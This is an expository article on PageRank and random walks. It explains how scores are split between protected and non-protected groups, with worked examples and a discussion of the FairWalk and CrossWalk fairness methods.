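# Fair random walks and fair PageRank: how scores are redistributed between protected and non-protected groups

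## Random walks, PageRank and a group's share of the score

PageRank scores the nodes of a network by how much time a random walker spends at each. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, used it in the prototype search engine Google, where a web page scored highly if many pages linked to it, or if a few high-scoring ones did. Researchers have since applied it to networks of people, genes, roads and software. When the people in a network belong to groups, such as women and men or a minority and a majority, each group's share of the score is the sum of its members' scores divided by the total. That share can differ considerably from the group's share of the population. Fair random walks and fair PageRank modify the method to raise or lower a group's share of the score, in some cases to an exact figure chosen beforehand.

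### Random walks and the transition matrix

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. A link may point one way, as when one account follows another, or run both ways, as between co-authors. On a random walk, a walker stands at a node, picks one of its outgoing links at random, moves along it, and repeats. The transition matrix P holds the odds: its entry P[i, j] is the probability that a walker at node i moves next to node j. If node i has three outgoing links and no reason to prefer any of them, each of its three neighbours gets 1/3. If the links carry weights, such as the number of papers two people have written together, the walker chooses in proportion to the weights. Every row of P covers all the moves open to a walker at one node, so every row sums to 1. (Some authors put the same numbers in columns, among them Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, a survey of the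 method's mathematics and uses. Only the order of multiplication changes.)

A node with no outgoing links, called a dead end, would have a row of zeros in the transition matrix and trap the walker, so it needs its own rule. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021) lets the walker jump from a dead end to any node with equal probability. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (Wang, Zhou and Gionis, 2025) instead draws the next node from the restart vector, which the next paragraphs explain. The two rules are the same when that vector is uniform. If a method changes the vector, the second rule also changes where the walker goes from every dead end.

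A plain random walk can also get trapped in a cluster of nodes that link only to one another. It can instead alternate between two halves of the network, so that the probability of being at each node never settles.

### Restarts and the PageRank equation

Restarts solve both problems. At each step, the walker follows a link with probability 1 − γ. With probability γ, the restart probability, it instead jumps to a node drawn from the restart vector v, which lists a probability for each node. Brin and Page pictured a web surfer who clicks from page to page, gets bored, and starts again at a random page. The usual settings are γ = 0.15 and a uniform v, which gives each of n nodes the probability 1/n. Much of the literature instead states the probability of following a link, called the damping factor. Brin and Page's damping factor of 0.85 corresponds to γ = 0.15.

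A node's PageRank is the long-run share of time that the walker spends there. The vector p of these scores satisfies

pᵀ = (1 − γ) pᵀP + γ vᵀ

where the T only signals that p and v are written as rows. For a single node j the equation reads p[j] = (1 − γ) Σᵢ p[i] P[i, j] + γ v[j]. The sum is the chance of arriving at j along a link from some node i, and the last term is the chance of landing there by a restart.

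The unknown scores appear on both sides of the equation, but they can be found by iteration. The procedure puts any starting probabilities into the right-hand side, then puts the result back in, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Gleich gives a short proof that this works. The true scores satisfy the equation exactly, so subtracting one round of the procedure from it cancels the restart terms and leaves a new error equal to the old error multiplied by (1 − γ)P. Multiplying by P moves error between nodes but cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, and the factor 1 − γ shrinks that sum every round. After k rounds the sum is at most 2(1 − γ)ᵏ, which is below 0.0006 for γ = 0.15 and k = 50. The same argument shows that the solution is unique, since the difference between two solutions would have to equal itself multiplied by (1 − γ)P, which is possible only if it is zero.

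Each round uses every link once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the network. Brin and Page could score 26 million web pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

### Personalised PageRank

The restart vector need not be uniform. Brin and Page mentioned restarting at a single page or a group of pages, which is now known as personalised PageRank. A walker that keeps returning to node i spends most of its time at or near i, so the scores measure how close, or how important, the other nodes are to i.

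Ordinary and personalised scores are tied together by a little algebra. Moving all the terms with p to one side of the equation gives pᵀ[I − (1 − γ)P] = γvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Hence

pᵀ = vᵀQ, with Q = γ[I − (1 − γ)P]⁻¹.

If the restart vector v puts all its probability on node i, then vᵀQ is row i of Q, so row i is the personalised PageRank of node i. In general, p[j] = Σᵢ v[i] Q[i, j]. Every PageRank vector is therefore an average of the personalised ones, weighted by the entries of v, and ordinary PageRank is the unweighted average over all nodes.

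Q[i, j] is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j when the next restart comes. This follows from the series Q = γ[I + (1 − γ)P + (1 − γ)²P² + …], where γ(1 − γ)ᵏ is the probability that the walker follows exactly k links before the next restart, and Pᵏ[i, j] is the probability that k links followed from i lead to j.

Q has one entry for every pair of nodes, which is too many to store for a large network. Jeh and Widom (2003), in *Scaling Personalized Web Search*, noted that computing and storing all personalised views of the web in advance was impractical. The equation pᵀ = vᵀQ is useful here mostly because it shows that the scores are linear in the restart vector v when P and γ are fixed.

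### What the scores decide

PageRank was first used for search, and Google still counts it among its core ranking systems, though it has changed a lot since launch. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues) describes how Twitter's "Who to Follow" service suggested accounts in 2013, when it was creating millions of connections a day. For each user, the service ran a random walk with restarts, much like personalised PageRank, and kept about 500 top-ranked accounts as the user's "circle of trust". A second random-walk algorithm then scored the accounts that those 500 followed. Twitter's search also gave more weight to posts by members of the user's circle.

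Other models also use the scores, for instance when classifiers take them as input features. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) presents HippoRAG 2, a system that finds passages of text for a language model to use. It runs personalised PageRank over a graph of phrases and passages and ranks the passages by their scores.

In all these cases, a low score puts its holder at a disadvantage. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) points out that people increasingly rely on such systems to decide whom to follow, cite or hire. A group whose members score low is harder to find. Follow suggestions based on the scores can also lead to new links, which then affect the next computation.

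### Group share and φ-fairness

Papers on the subject usually colour the nodes. Red nodes carry the protected attribute, such as being a woman in a male-dominated field, and form the protected group R; blue nodes are all the rest and form group B. The group share of R is the sum of its members' scores,

p(R) = Σ p[i], taken over all nodes i in R,

and since all the scores together make 1, the blue share is 1 − p(R). Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues call PageRank φ-fair on a network if p(R) = φ, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody has to choose. The usual first choice is the group's share of the population, |R|/n. A group that makes up 30% of the nodes should then hold 30% of the score, a condition known as demographic parity. Pitoura, in *Pagerank Fairness in Networks*, also mentions φ = 0.5, which asks that the two groups be equally important whatever their sizes. With more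 than two groups, each gets its own target and the targets sum to 1.

Whether a group's share of PageRank is fair depends on the chosen target, φ. *FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) divides the test network POLBOOKS into red and blue nodes, and ordinary PageRank gives the red group a share of 0.47. That is close to a target of 0.5 but far below the 0.9 that the paper uses to illustrate its method. This definition of fairness also restricts only the total, so a group can reach its target while one member holds nearly all of the group's score.

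The red group also has a share of each node's personalised PageRank. For node i, this share is Q_R[i], the sum of the red entries in row i of Q. The group's overall share is the weighted average p(R) = Σᵢ v[i] Q_R[i]. Pitoura reads Q_R[i] as the weight that node i places on the red group, and p(R) as the group's weight in the whole network.

### A four-node example

Suppose a blue hub h is linked in both directions to three leaves, one red (r) and two blue (b1 and b2), so there are no dead ends. When the walker doesn't restart, it moves from h to each leaf with probability 1/3, and from any leaf back to h. The restart probability γ is 0.2 and restarts are uniform over the four nodes, so each node receives 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 from restarts.

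The walker reaches the hub by a link whenever the last position was a leaf, and the leaves together hold 1 − p[h]. So

p[h] = 0.8 × (1 − p[h]) + 0.05,

which gives 1.8 p[h] = 0.85 and p[h] = 17/36 ≈ 0.472. Each leaf gets a third of what flows out of the hub, plus its restarts:

p[r] = p[b1] = p[b2] = 0.8 × (17/36)/3 + 0.05 = 19/108 ≈ 0.176.

Repeating the update leads to the same scores. If all four nodes start at 0.25, the hub's score runs 0.25, 0.65, 0.33, 0.586, 0.381 and so on, alternating above and below 0.472 while the gap shrinks by a fifth each round. The score comes within 0.001 of 0.472 after 25 rounds. Without restarts, it would alternate between 0.25 and 0.75 forever.

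The rows of Q show how the view changes with the restart node:

| Walker restarts at | h | r | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.556 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| r | 0.444 | 0.319 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| b1 | 0.444 | 0.119 | 0.319 | 0.119 |
| b2 | 0.444 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.319 |
| any node, equally often | 0.472 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

The last row, ordinary PageRank, is the average of the four rows above it. Because r is the only red node, its column is also the red share, which ranges from 0.119 for a walker based at a blue leaf to 0.319 for one based at r.

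Red nodes make up 25% of this network and receive 17.6% of the score, so with φ = 0.25 the scores are not φ-fair. The red group is short by 2/27, or about 0.074. The whole shortfall comes from the hub being blue, since r has the same score as b1 and b2, which hold the same position in the network. Targeted fairness, a variant of the definition by Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues, compares the groups only within a chosen subset of nodes. Among the three leaves, r is one third of the nodes and holds one third of the score, so the scores already meet the target on that subset. The calculation doesn't determine whether the hub should be included in the comparison.

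### Four places to intervene

A method that changes the red share has to change either part of the equation or its result. It can alter the probabilities in P, which determine the walker's next step, without changing the network. In the example, only the hub offers a choice of next step, so such a method would send the walker from h to r more often than one time in three.

A restart vector v that favours red nodes, or nodes from which the walker soon reaches red ones, also raises p(R) without changing any links. Wang and colleagues object that the restart vector in personalised PageRank represents a user's interests and should not be adjusted. They also show why raising γ is of little use. With γ = 1 and each group's target share spread evenly over its members, any φ can be reached, but the walker no longer follows links. In the example, every node would score 0.25, so the hub would rank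 no higher than a leaf.

A method can also change the links by recommending connections. If people accept them, the network that ordinary PageRank runs on changes. Pitoura considers this more effective than modifying the algorithm. Wang and colleagues find it less practical because it depends on people accepting the recommendations.

The remaining option is to leave the walk unchanged and correct the final scores. Here that would mean moving 0.074 from the blue nodes to r, and the method would have to specify how to split the loss between the hub and the two blue leaves.

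## Why PageRank gives groups unequal shares

In the four-node example, the red group falls short because the one well-linked node is blue. In a larger network, many links carry score back and forth between the groups, and a group's share depends on how much it passes out and how much it gets back. Two averages capture this traffic. When the walker follows a link from a red node, let x be the probability that it lands on a blue one. When it follows a link from a blue node, let y be the probability that it lands on a red one. Both averages weight each node by its score. Write s for |R|/n, the red group's share of the nodes. Summing the PageRank equation over the red nodes, with uniform restarts, gives

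p(R) = (1 − γ)[(1 − x) p(R) + y (1 − p(R))] + γs.

The first term in the square brackets is the score that stays among the red nodes, and the second is the score that comes over from the blue ones. Solving for p(R) and rearranging gives

p(R) = w s + (1 − w) y/(x + y), with w = γ/[γ + (1 − γ)(x + y)].

So the red share is a weighted average. Restarts alone would give the red group its population share, s. Links alone would give it y/(x + y), the share at which the flow out of the group equals the flow in. The more links cross between the groups, the smaller w, the weight on s, becomes. In the example, x = 1 because the red leaf's only link leads to the blue hub, and y is about 0.19 because the hub is the only blue node that links to a red one. Links alone would give the red group 0.16 and restarts alone 0.25. With w = 0.17, the average is 0.176, as before.

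PageRank therefore gives the red group less than its population share whenever y/(x + y) is below s. If the two groups never link to each other, w equals 1 and p(R) equals s, so each group gets exactly its population share.

### Group size, homophily and popular nodes

Homophily and preferential attachment push x and y away from balance in real networks. Homophily is the tendency of nodes to link to their own group, and preferential attachment is the tendency of new nodes to link to nodes that already have many links. *FairSNA* (Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy, 2024), a survey of fairness in social network analysis, attributes the "glass ceiling" in networks to the combination of the two. This glass ceiling means that members of a minority rarely reach the top ranks, even when they are comparable to members of the majority.

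Avin, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, built both habits into a model of a growing network, which Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues later used to study PageRank. The network starts small and gains one node at a time, each red with a fixed probability and otherwise blue. The new node picks an existing node with probability proportional to the number of links that node already has. The link forms with probability α if the two nodes have the same colour and 1 − α if they don't. If no link forms, the new node picks again until one does. Values of α above 0.5 mean homophily, 0.5 means that colour plays no role (neutral linking), and values below 0.5 mean heterophily, a preference for the other group.

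Suppose that 30% of nodes are red, that α = 0.7 for everyone, and that red nodes hold 30% of all link ends (each link has two). A red newcomer picks a red node and links to it with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and picks a blue node and links to it with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so half of its links go to red nodes. For a blue newcomer, the two probabilities are 0.09 and 0.49, so 16% of its links go to red nodes. Since 70% of newcomers are blue, red nodes receive about 26% of the new links.

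Preferential attachment then compounds the loss. Red nodes now have fewer links, so newcomers link to them less often, and their share of link ends gradually falls to about 27%. It would settle at 28% if newcomers chose existing nodes without regard to popularity. If the groups were equal in size, both colours would be in the same position and neither would lose.

The loss is much larger among the best-linked nodes. *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* (Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau, 2024) restates a theorem by Avin and colleagues. In a large network grown by the model, the number of nodes with at least k links falls roughly as k to the power −β, where β is below 3 for the blue majority and above 3 for the red minority. If the exponents were 2.8 and 3.2, for example, the ratio of red to blue nodes would shrink by a factor of 2.5 with every tenfold increase in k. The exponents are equal, and there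 is no glass ceiling, when the groups are the same size, when linking ignores colour, or when the groups never link to each other.

### Which group loses

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues generated networks from this model with the red group at 10% to 90% of the nodes and α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They ran ordinary PageRank on each network and compared the red group's share of the score with its share of the nodes. In the symmetric experiments, both groups had the same α. In the asymmetric ones, the blue group was neutral and only the red group's α varied. Asymmetry also occurs in real networks, and Saxena and colleagues cite an Instagram dataset in which men linked to their own group much more strongly than women did.

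The arithmetic of the previous example, repeated for a red group that makes up 30% of the nodes, indicates what to expect.

| Linking | α for red newcomers | α for blue newcomers | Red share of link ends in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Both homophilic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Both heterophilic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Red homophilic, blue neutral | 0.9 | 0.5 | 43% |
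| Red heterophilic, blue neutral | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24% |

The simulated PageRank shares moved in the same directions. When both groups were homophilic, the network split into two clusters with few links between them, and the shares were almost fair, though the smaller group lost very slightly. When both were heterophilic, the larger group lost, and it lost most when the sizes were very unequal. Most new nodes then belong to the majority and link to the minority, so a few minority nodes collect many links.

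In the asymmetric experiments, whether a group gained or lost depended on its linking preferences rather than its size. A homophilic red group gained at the expense of the neutral blue group, because red nodes passed little score to blue nodes while blue nodes linked to both groups without preference. A heterophilic red group lost because its nodes passed much of their score to blue nodes. Both effects grew with the size of the red group. A protected group can therefore hold more than its population share, and a majority can hold less.

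Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues also computed the red share of each node's personalised PageRank, Q_R[i] from the previous section. They called a network fair at this level if the distributions of Q_R[i] for red and blue nodes overlapped and were centred on the red population share. In their simulations, only neutral linking with groups of equal size passed both tests, and they offer no proof of this result.

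Neutral linking makes the totals fair on average whatever the group sizes, so equal sizes must matter for the individual nodes. This is probably because a walker who leaves a poorly linked node often steps straight back to it, so walks from any node favour that node's own colour. If red nodes are a share s of the network, a fraction m of the walker's time comes from such returns, and the rest follows the population shares, then walks from red nodes exceed the target share of time on red, s, by m(1 − s), and walks from blue nodes fall short of it by ms. When red nodes are 10% of the network, they miss the target by nine times as much as blue nodes do. With equal groups, both miss it by m/2, in opposite directions.

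### Four real networks

The same researchers measured four real networks. The books network has 92 books on US politics, linked if the same customers bought them. The blogs network has 1,222 political weblogs that link to one another. The dblp network has 13,015 authors in data mining and databases, linked by joint papers, and the twitter network has 18,470 accounts linked by political retweets. The red group is women in dblp and the political left in the other three.

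They also measured how often each group links to the other, relative to the rate expected from the other group's size. If we take the other group's population share as that expected rate, we can convert these ratios into rough values of x and y. With γ = 0.15, the formula above gives an estimate to compare with the measured share.

| Network | Red share of nodes | Red share of PageRank | x (red to blue) | y (blue to red) | Estimate from x and y |
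|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| books | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| blogs | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| dblp | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| twitter | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The estimates use no information about individual nodes, yet they come within 0.03 of every measured share. They also show why the networks differ. About 15% of the links from left-leaning blogs lead to right-leaning ones, but only about 2% of the links from right-leaning blogs lead to left-leaning ones, so on balance score moves from left to right. In dblp the groups differ greatly in size, but authors choose co-authors almost without regard to gender, so each group's share of the score stays close to its share of the authors. In twitter, links alone would give the red group a share of only 0.40, but few links cross between the groups, so restarts keep its share near 0.61.

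The shares also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) used the same 1,222 blogs as Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues, but with 16,717 links instead of 19,089, and found a red share of 0.25 instead of 0.33. For the same 18,470 Twitter accounts, with 48,053 links instead of 61,157, they found 0.61, so the shortfall disappeared. The researchers probably differed in which links they kept and whether they counted repeated ones, which would explain much of this. Left-leaning blogs are at a disadvantage in both versions of the data, but a gap of 0.04, as in the Twitter data, is too small to rely on.

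Large gaps between a group's total share of PageRank and its share of the nodes are also uncommon. Kariotakis and Konar list 16 networks with two groups, including Twitch friendships and GitHub followers. In all 14 whose links run both ways, each group's share of PageRank is within 0.01 of its share of the nodes. Without restarts, a walker on such a network visits each node in proportion to its number of links, so a group gets less than its share of the nodes only if its members have fewer links on average. In a network of one-way links, a group's members can link to many nodes but receive few links. The blogs network, one of the two with one-way links, has by far the largest gap of the 16.

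### The polarised books network

PageRank can be split fairly between groups overall even when the personalised PageRank of individual nodes is very lopsided. The clearest case is the books dataset, where red nodes receive 0.46 of the total PageRank, almost exactly their share of the nodes. But when Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues computed personalised PageRank for every book, the left-leaning books gave red nodes 80% to 100% of the score and the right-leaning books gave them 0% to 20%. Hardly any book gave red nodes a share near the average.

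The two-group formula also accounts for this. If every red node has the same x and every blue node the same y, a walker that always restarts at a red node gives the red group a share of w + (1 − w) y/(x + y). One that always restarts at a blue node gives it (1 − w) y/(x + y), which is lower by exactly w. In the books network, only about 3% of each side's links cross, which makes w about 0.73. The red share is then 86% for a walker based at a left-leaning book and 13% for one based at a right-leaning book, both inside the measured ranges.

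Ordinary PageRank averages these views over all the books, which gives 0.47 × 0.86 + 0.53 × 0.13 ≈ 0.47. The leanings cancel because the groups are close in size and equally closed to each other. The total depends on the balance between x and y, while the polarisation depends on their sum, so you can't tell from a fair total how divided the network is. For example, if the last links between left and right were cut, the total would be exactly fair even though the views would be completely one-sided.

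How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A single list of the most important political books would treat the two sides about equally. A service that recommended books by personalised PageRank would show left-leaning readers almost only left-leaning books, and right-leaning readers almost only right-leaning ones. Such cases led Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues to propose the stricter requirement that every node's personalised PageRank be fair.

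For blogs, the same calculation gives a red share of about 57% for a walker based at a left-leaning blog and only 5% for one based at a right-leaning blog. These imbalances don't cancel out, and the total is unfair too.

### Later analyses

Two later studies measured how many minority nodes reach the top of the ranking, rather than the minority's total score. Espín-Noboa and colleagues ran PageRank and Twitter's "Who to Follow" algorithm on synthetic directed networks with preferential attachment and homophily. They found that minority representation in the top ranks depended mainly on the majority's linking habits. Minorities were under-represented when the majority was homophilic, proportionally represented when it was neutral, and over-represented when it was heterophilic. This fits the formula, since y is the rate at which the majority links to the minority.

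Stoica and colleagues compared PageRank with a ranking by number of incoming links. They used the growth model of Avin and colleagues to generate networks of 1,000 nodes, with a red minority of 30%, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. PageRank reproduced the bias of the link-count ranking for most of the list, but the minority did somewhat better at the very top.

Their theorem concerns a different algorithm, HITS, which gives each node two scores. A node's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of nodes that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of nodes it links to. Using an approximation that replaces random quantities with their averages, Stoica and colleagues proved that red nodes get lower authority scores than blue nodes with the same number of incoming links, and that the gap widens as homophily increases. Unlike PageRank, HITS does not divide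 a node's score among its outgoing links or discount long paths through restarts, so well-linked majority nodes keep raising one another's scores.

On real data, PageRank was less predictable. Stoica and colleagues tested it on citations among 1,281 physics papers, citations among 1.2 million computer scientists, and likes and comments on Instagram. The physics network was the most homophilic of the three, yet PageRank kept the minority field close to its population share through most of the ranking. It did the same for men, the minority on Instagram. Among the computer scientists, where homophily was weakest, PageRank reproduced the under-representation of women found in the citation counts.

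Homophily alone can't explain that pattern. Stoica and colleagues suspect that it also depends on the number of outgoing links, which varies in real networks but is constant in their model. PageRank splits an author's score among everyone the author cites, so a citation from someone who cites thousands of people passes on very little of that person's score. If the citations women receive come more often from such authors, women's PageRank would stay low even where homophily is weak.

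## FairWalk and CrossWalk: changing which neighbour the walk visits next

A group gets too little PageRank when walkers leave it too often or enter it too rarely, so one remedy is to change how the walker chooses among the links at each node. FairWalk and CrossWalk do this without adding or removing any links. Both come from research on node embeddings, in which random walks supply the training data for a machine-learning model. They were designed to make friend suggestions and predictions fairer rather than to make PageRank fairer. But each method produces a new transition matrix P, and PageRank can be computed from it as usual.

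### From walks to vectors

An embedding gives every node a list of numbers, called a vector, so that nodes with similar surroundings get similar vectors. One of the best-known embedding methods, node2vec (Grover and Leskovec, 2016), adapts skip-gram, a model from language processing that learns a vector for each word by trying to predict the words near it in a text. Node2vec treats a network as a document, with random walks as its sentences and nodes as its words.

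The procedure starts several walks at every node and records the nodes each walk visits, which in the four-node network might give h, r, h, b2, h. It then looks for vectors f that make these sequences as probable as possible. The model's probability that node n appears near node u is

Pr(n | u) = exp(f(n)·f(u)) / Σᵥ exp(f(v)·f(u)),

where f(n)·f(u) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum runs over all nodes v. Training raises f(n)·f(u) for pairs that often occur close together in the walks. Computing the full sum is expensive, so the training approximates it from a sample of nodes.

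Grover and Leskovec also let the user steer the walk with adjustable parameters, whereas DeepWalk, an earlier method, used plain walks. Walks that stay near their starting point produce vectors that reflect a node's role, such as being a hub, while walks that travel further produce vectors that reflect communities. In their tests, node2vec beat the best existing methods by up to 26.7% at classifying nodes and up to 12.6% at predicting missing links. Friend suggestion is a form of link prediction, since a service looks for unlinked pairs of users whose vectors resemble those of linked pairs.

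The vectors depend on which nodes the walks visit. If walks from red nodes seldom reach blue ones, red and blue nodes rarely appear in the same sequence, and the model places them far apart. A small or poorly linked group also appears in few sequences, so the model has little data to learn from.

### FairWalk's rule

Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, kept the training step of node2vec and replaced the choice of the next node. At each step, the walker does the following:

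1. It lists the groups that occur among the current node's neighbours.
2. It picks one of those groups, each with the same probability.
3. It picks one neighbour from that group, again with equal probability.

Under FairWalk, a walker at node u moves to neighbour v with probability 1/(g × m), where g is the number of groups among u's neighbours and m is the number of u's neighbours in v's group. For a user with 90 friends from one group and 10 from another, a plain walk visits each friend next with probability 1/100. FairWalk changes this to 1/180 for each of the 90 and 1/20 for each of the 10, so a friend from the smaller group is nine times as likely to come next as one from the larger group.

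A group with no members among a user's neighbours gets zero probability, because the walker can only follow existing links. If all of the neighbours belong to one group, the rule is the same as the plain walk.

### The four-node example

At the hub, a plain walker moves to each leaf with probability 1/3. Under FairWalk, it first picks a colour uniformly at random and then picks a leaf of that colour uniformly at random, so it moves to r with probability 1/2 and to each blue leaf with probability 1/4.

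With restarts as before (γ = 0.2, uniform), the hub keeps its score of 17/36 ≈ 0.472, because every leaf still sends all its traffic there. The red leaf's score becomes

p[r] = 0.8 × (17/36) × 1/2 + 0.05 = 43/180 ≈ 0.239,

and each blue leaf's score falls from 0.176 to 0.144. The red share has risen from 0.176 to 0.239. That is short of the population share of 0.25, and far from the 0.5 that a rule of equal chances might suggest.

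The red share is 0.239 rather than 0.5 because the equal chances apply only at the hub, where the walker spends 47% of its time. The rest of the time it is on a leaf, and its next node is blue whatever the rule. To bring the red share to exactly 0.25, the walker would have to move from the hub to r with probability 9/17 ≈ 0.529. FairWalk has no way to calculate this probability, which depends on the whole network and on γ.

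Without restarts, the walker would spend half its time at the hub and a quarter at r, so the red share would be 0.25. This only coincidentally matches the fraction of nodes that are red. If the hub had a third blue leaf, the walker would still spend a quarter of its time at r, although only a fifth of the nodes would be red.

### Friend suggestions on Instagram

Rahman and colleagues tested FairWalk on Instagram data from 2016. The London data had 53,902 users and 165,184 links, and the Los Angeles data had 82,607 users and 482,305 links. Two users are linked if they follow each other. The researchers grouped users by gender and by race, both inferred from profile pictures with face-analysis software, which is error-prone. About 62% of users in both cities were women.

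The researchers hid a fifth of the links and used the rest to learn a vector of 128 numbers for each user, with 20 walks of 80 steps from each user. They then trained a classifier to tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. For each user, they took the 100 non-friends with the most similar vectors as candidates, and recommended the pairs whose classifier scores were in the top 20%. They repeated this five times, hiding a different fifth each time.

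To measure bias, they sorted pairs of users by the groups of both members. Gender gives four types of pair (woman to woman, woman to man and so on) and race gives nine. They then defined two measures:

- **Statistical parity.** For each type, divide the number of recommended pairs by the number of possible pairs. The bias is the variance of these rates, which is zero if every type of pair has the same chance of a recommendation.
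- **Equality of representation.** Count the recommended pairs of each type. The bias is the variance of the counts, which is zero if every type receives the same number of recommendations, however small the groups are.

The second standard, equality of representation, is very demanding. It requires the same number of recommendations for each type of pair, yet in London about 0.1% of all possible pairs are two Asian users and about 65% are two Caucasian users.

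| Fall in bias with FairWalk, compared with node2vec | Los Angeles, gender | Los Angeles, race | London, gender | London, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 61% | 68% | 91% | 61% |
| Equality of representation | 36% | 23% | 26% | 21% |

These percentages are larger than the fall in the differences between rates, because variance is based on squared differences. A 61% fall in variance means that the typical difference between rates fell by about 38%, and a 91% fall means about 70%. In every case, FairWalk recommended fewer pairs of the same gender or race and more mixed pairs.

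Rahman and colleagues also measured representation for each user. They averaged each group's share of a user's recommendations over all users and reported how far the average was from an equal share, which is 1/2 for gender and 1/3 for race.

| Group | Share of users | Share of node2vec's recommendations | Share of FairWalk's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, men | 37.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% |
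| Los Angeles, African | 21.9% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Los Angeles, Caucasian | 72.2% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Los Angeles, Asian | 5.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| London, men | 37.7% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| London, African | 15.9% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| London, Caucasian | 80.7% | 80.7% | 75.0% |
| London, Asian | 3.4% | 3.5% | 5.1% |

On average, node2vec already recommended each racial group almost exactly in proportion to its size. FairWalk moved every group towards an equal share and therefore away from its population share. This was partial progress towards equal shares, but it overshot for anyone whose goal is demographic parity.

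As in the polarised books network, however, such averages can hide one-sided results for individual users. The statistical-parity measure reveals these because it compares same-group pairs with mixed ones, and FairWalk made the most difference on this measure.

FairWalk was less accurate than node2vec when Rahman and colleagues checked the recommendations against the hidden friendships. Its precision (the proportion of recommended pairs that were hidden friends) and recall (the proportion of hidden friendships that were recommended) were always lower. The loss was largest for race, where the rule has to balance three groups, one of them very large.

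The researchers argue that this is to be expected, because the hidden friendships formed in a network that was already biased, so a method that predicts fewer of them repeats less of that bias. This is plausible, but the test can't distinguish a good suggestion that breaks an old pattern from one that the user would ignore. Telling them apart would take data on which suggestions people accept.

### CrossWalk

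Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *CrossWalk* that FairWalk changes nothing at a node whose neighbours all belong to one group. This is true of the leaves in the four-node example and of most nodes in a segregated network. They describe a small group whose only connection to the outside is through one member, u. Under FairWalk, a walker that starts elsewhere in the group moves as it would on a plain walk until it happens to reach u, which may take a long time. CrossWalk steers the walker towards u from the start.

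The method first estimates how close each node is to other groups. It runs a number of short walks from node v and computes

m(v) = (visits to nodes outside v's group) / (number of walks × length of each walk).

The value of m is near 0 for a node deep inside its group and larger for a node whose walks soon leave the group. In the four-node example, with walks of three nodes including the start, the expected m is 5/9 for the red leaf and 1/9 for each blue node.

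CrossWalk then gives every link a new weight. It has two parameters. One is α, a number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the homophily parameter of the growth model. The other is an exponent t above 0, which Khajehnejad and colleagues write as p. If w[v, u] is the original weight of the link from v to u, and u belongs to v's own group, the new weight is

w′[v, u] = (1 − α) × w[v, u] m(u)ᵗ / Σ w[v, z] m(z)ᵗ,

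where the sum covers v's neighbours in its own group. If u belongs to another group, the new weight is

w′[v, u] = (α / k) × w[v, u] m(u)ᵗ / Σ w[v, z] m(z)ᵗ,

where the sum covers v's neighbours in u's group and k is the number of other groups among v's neighbours. The walker chooses links in proportion to the new weights.

In CrossWalk, a walker at a node with neighbours both inside and outside the node's group leaves that group with probability α, split equally among the other groups present, and stays with probability 1 − α. If the node has no neighbours in its own group, the walker always leaves, regardless of α. FairWalk has no such parameter. It chooses each group present among the neighbours with equal probability, so at a node with neighbours from five groups, including its own, the walker stays in the group with probability 1/5.

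Within a node's own group, a larger exponent t makes CrossWalk favour neighbours near the boundary more strongly. Suppose a node has two neighbours, both in its own group, with m = 0.4 and m = 0.1 and equal link weights. FairWalk would choose each half the time. CrossWalk chooses the neighbour with m = 0.4, which is nearer the boundary, 80% of the time with t = 1 and 94% with t = 2.

If no short walk from a neighbour left the group, that neighbour has m = 0 and the link to it gets a weight of zero, so the walker never follows that link. If all of a node's neighbours have m = 0, the formula divides zero by zero, and the published pseudocode has no rule for that case. Avoiding this division requires enough short walks, or long enough ones.

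In the four-node example, the values of m cancel out because the red leaf is the hub's only red neighbour and the two blue leaves are equally close to the boundary. The walker therefore moves from h to r with probability α and to each blue leaf with probability (1 − α)/2, which gives a red share of 0.05 + 0.378α.

| Walk | Probability of moving from h to r | Red share |
|---|---|---|
| CrossWalk, α = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.144 |
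| Plain walk | 0.333 | 0.176 |
| FairWalk, or CrossWalk with α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.239 |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.250 |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.314 |

A small α lowers the red share below that of the plain walk. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that if a proportion β of a boundary node's neighbours belong to other groups, the walker crosses more often than in the plain walk only when α exceeds β, and they recommend larger values of α for networks with many links between groups. The hub has β = 1/3. The example can also reach 0.25 exactly, but only because the walker has a choice at just one node and the arithmetic is simple enough to solve for α.

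### What CrossWalk's experiments measured

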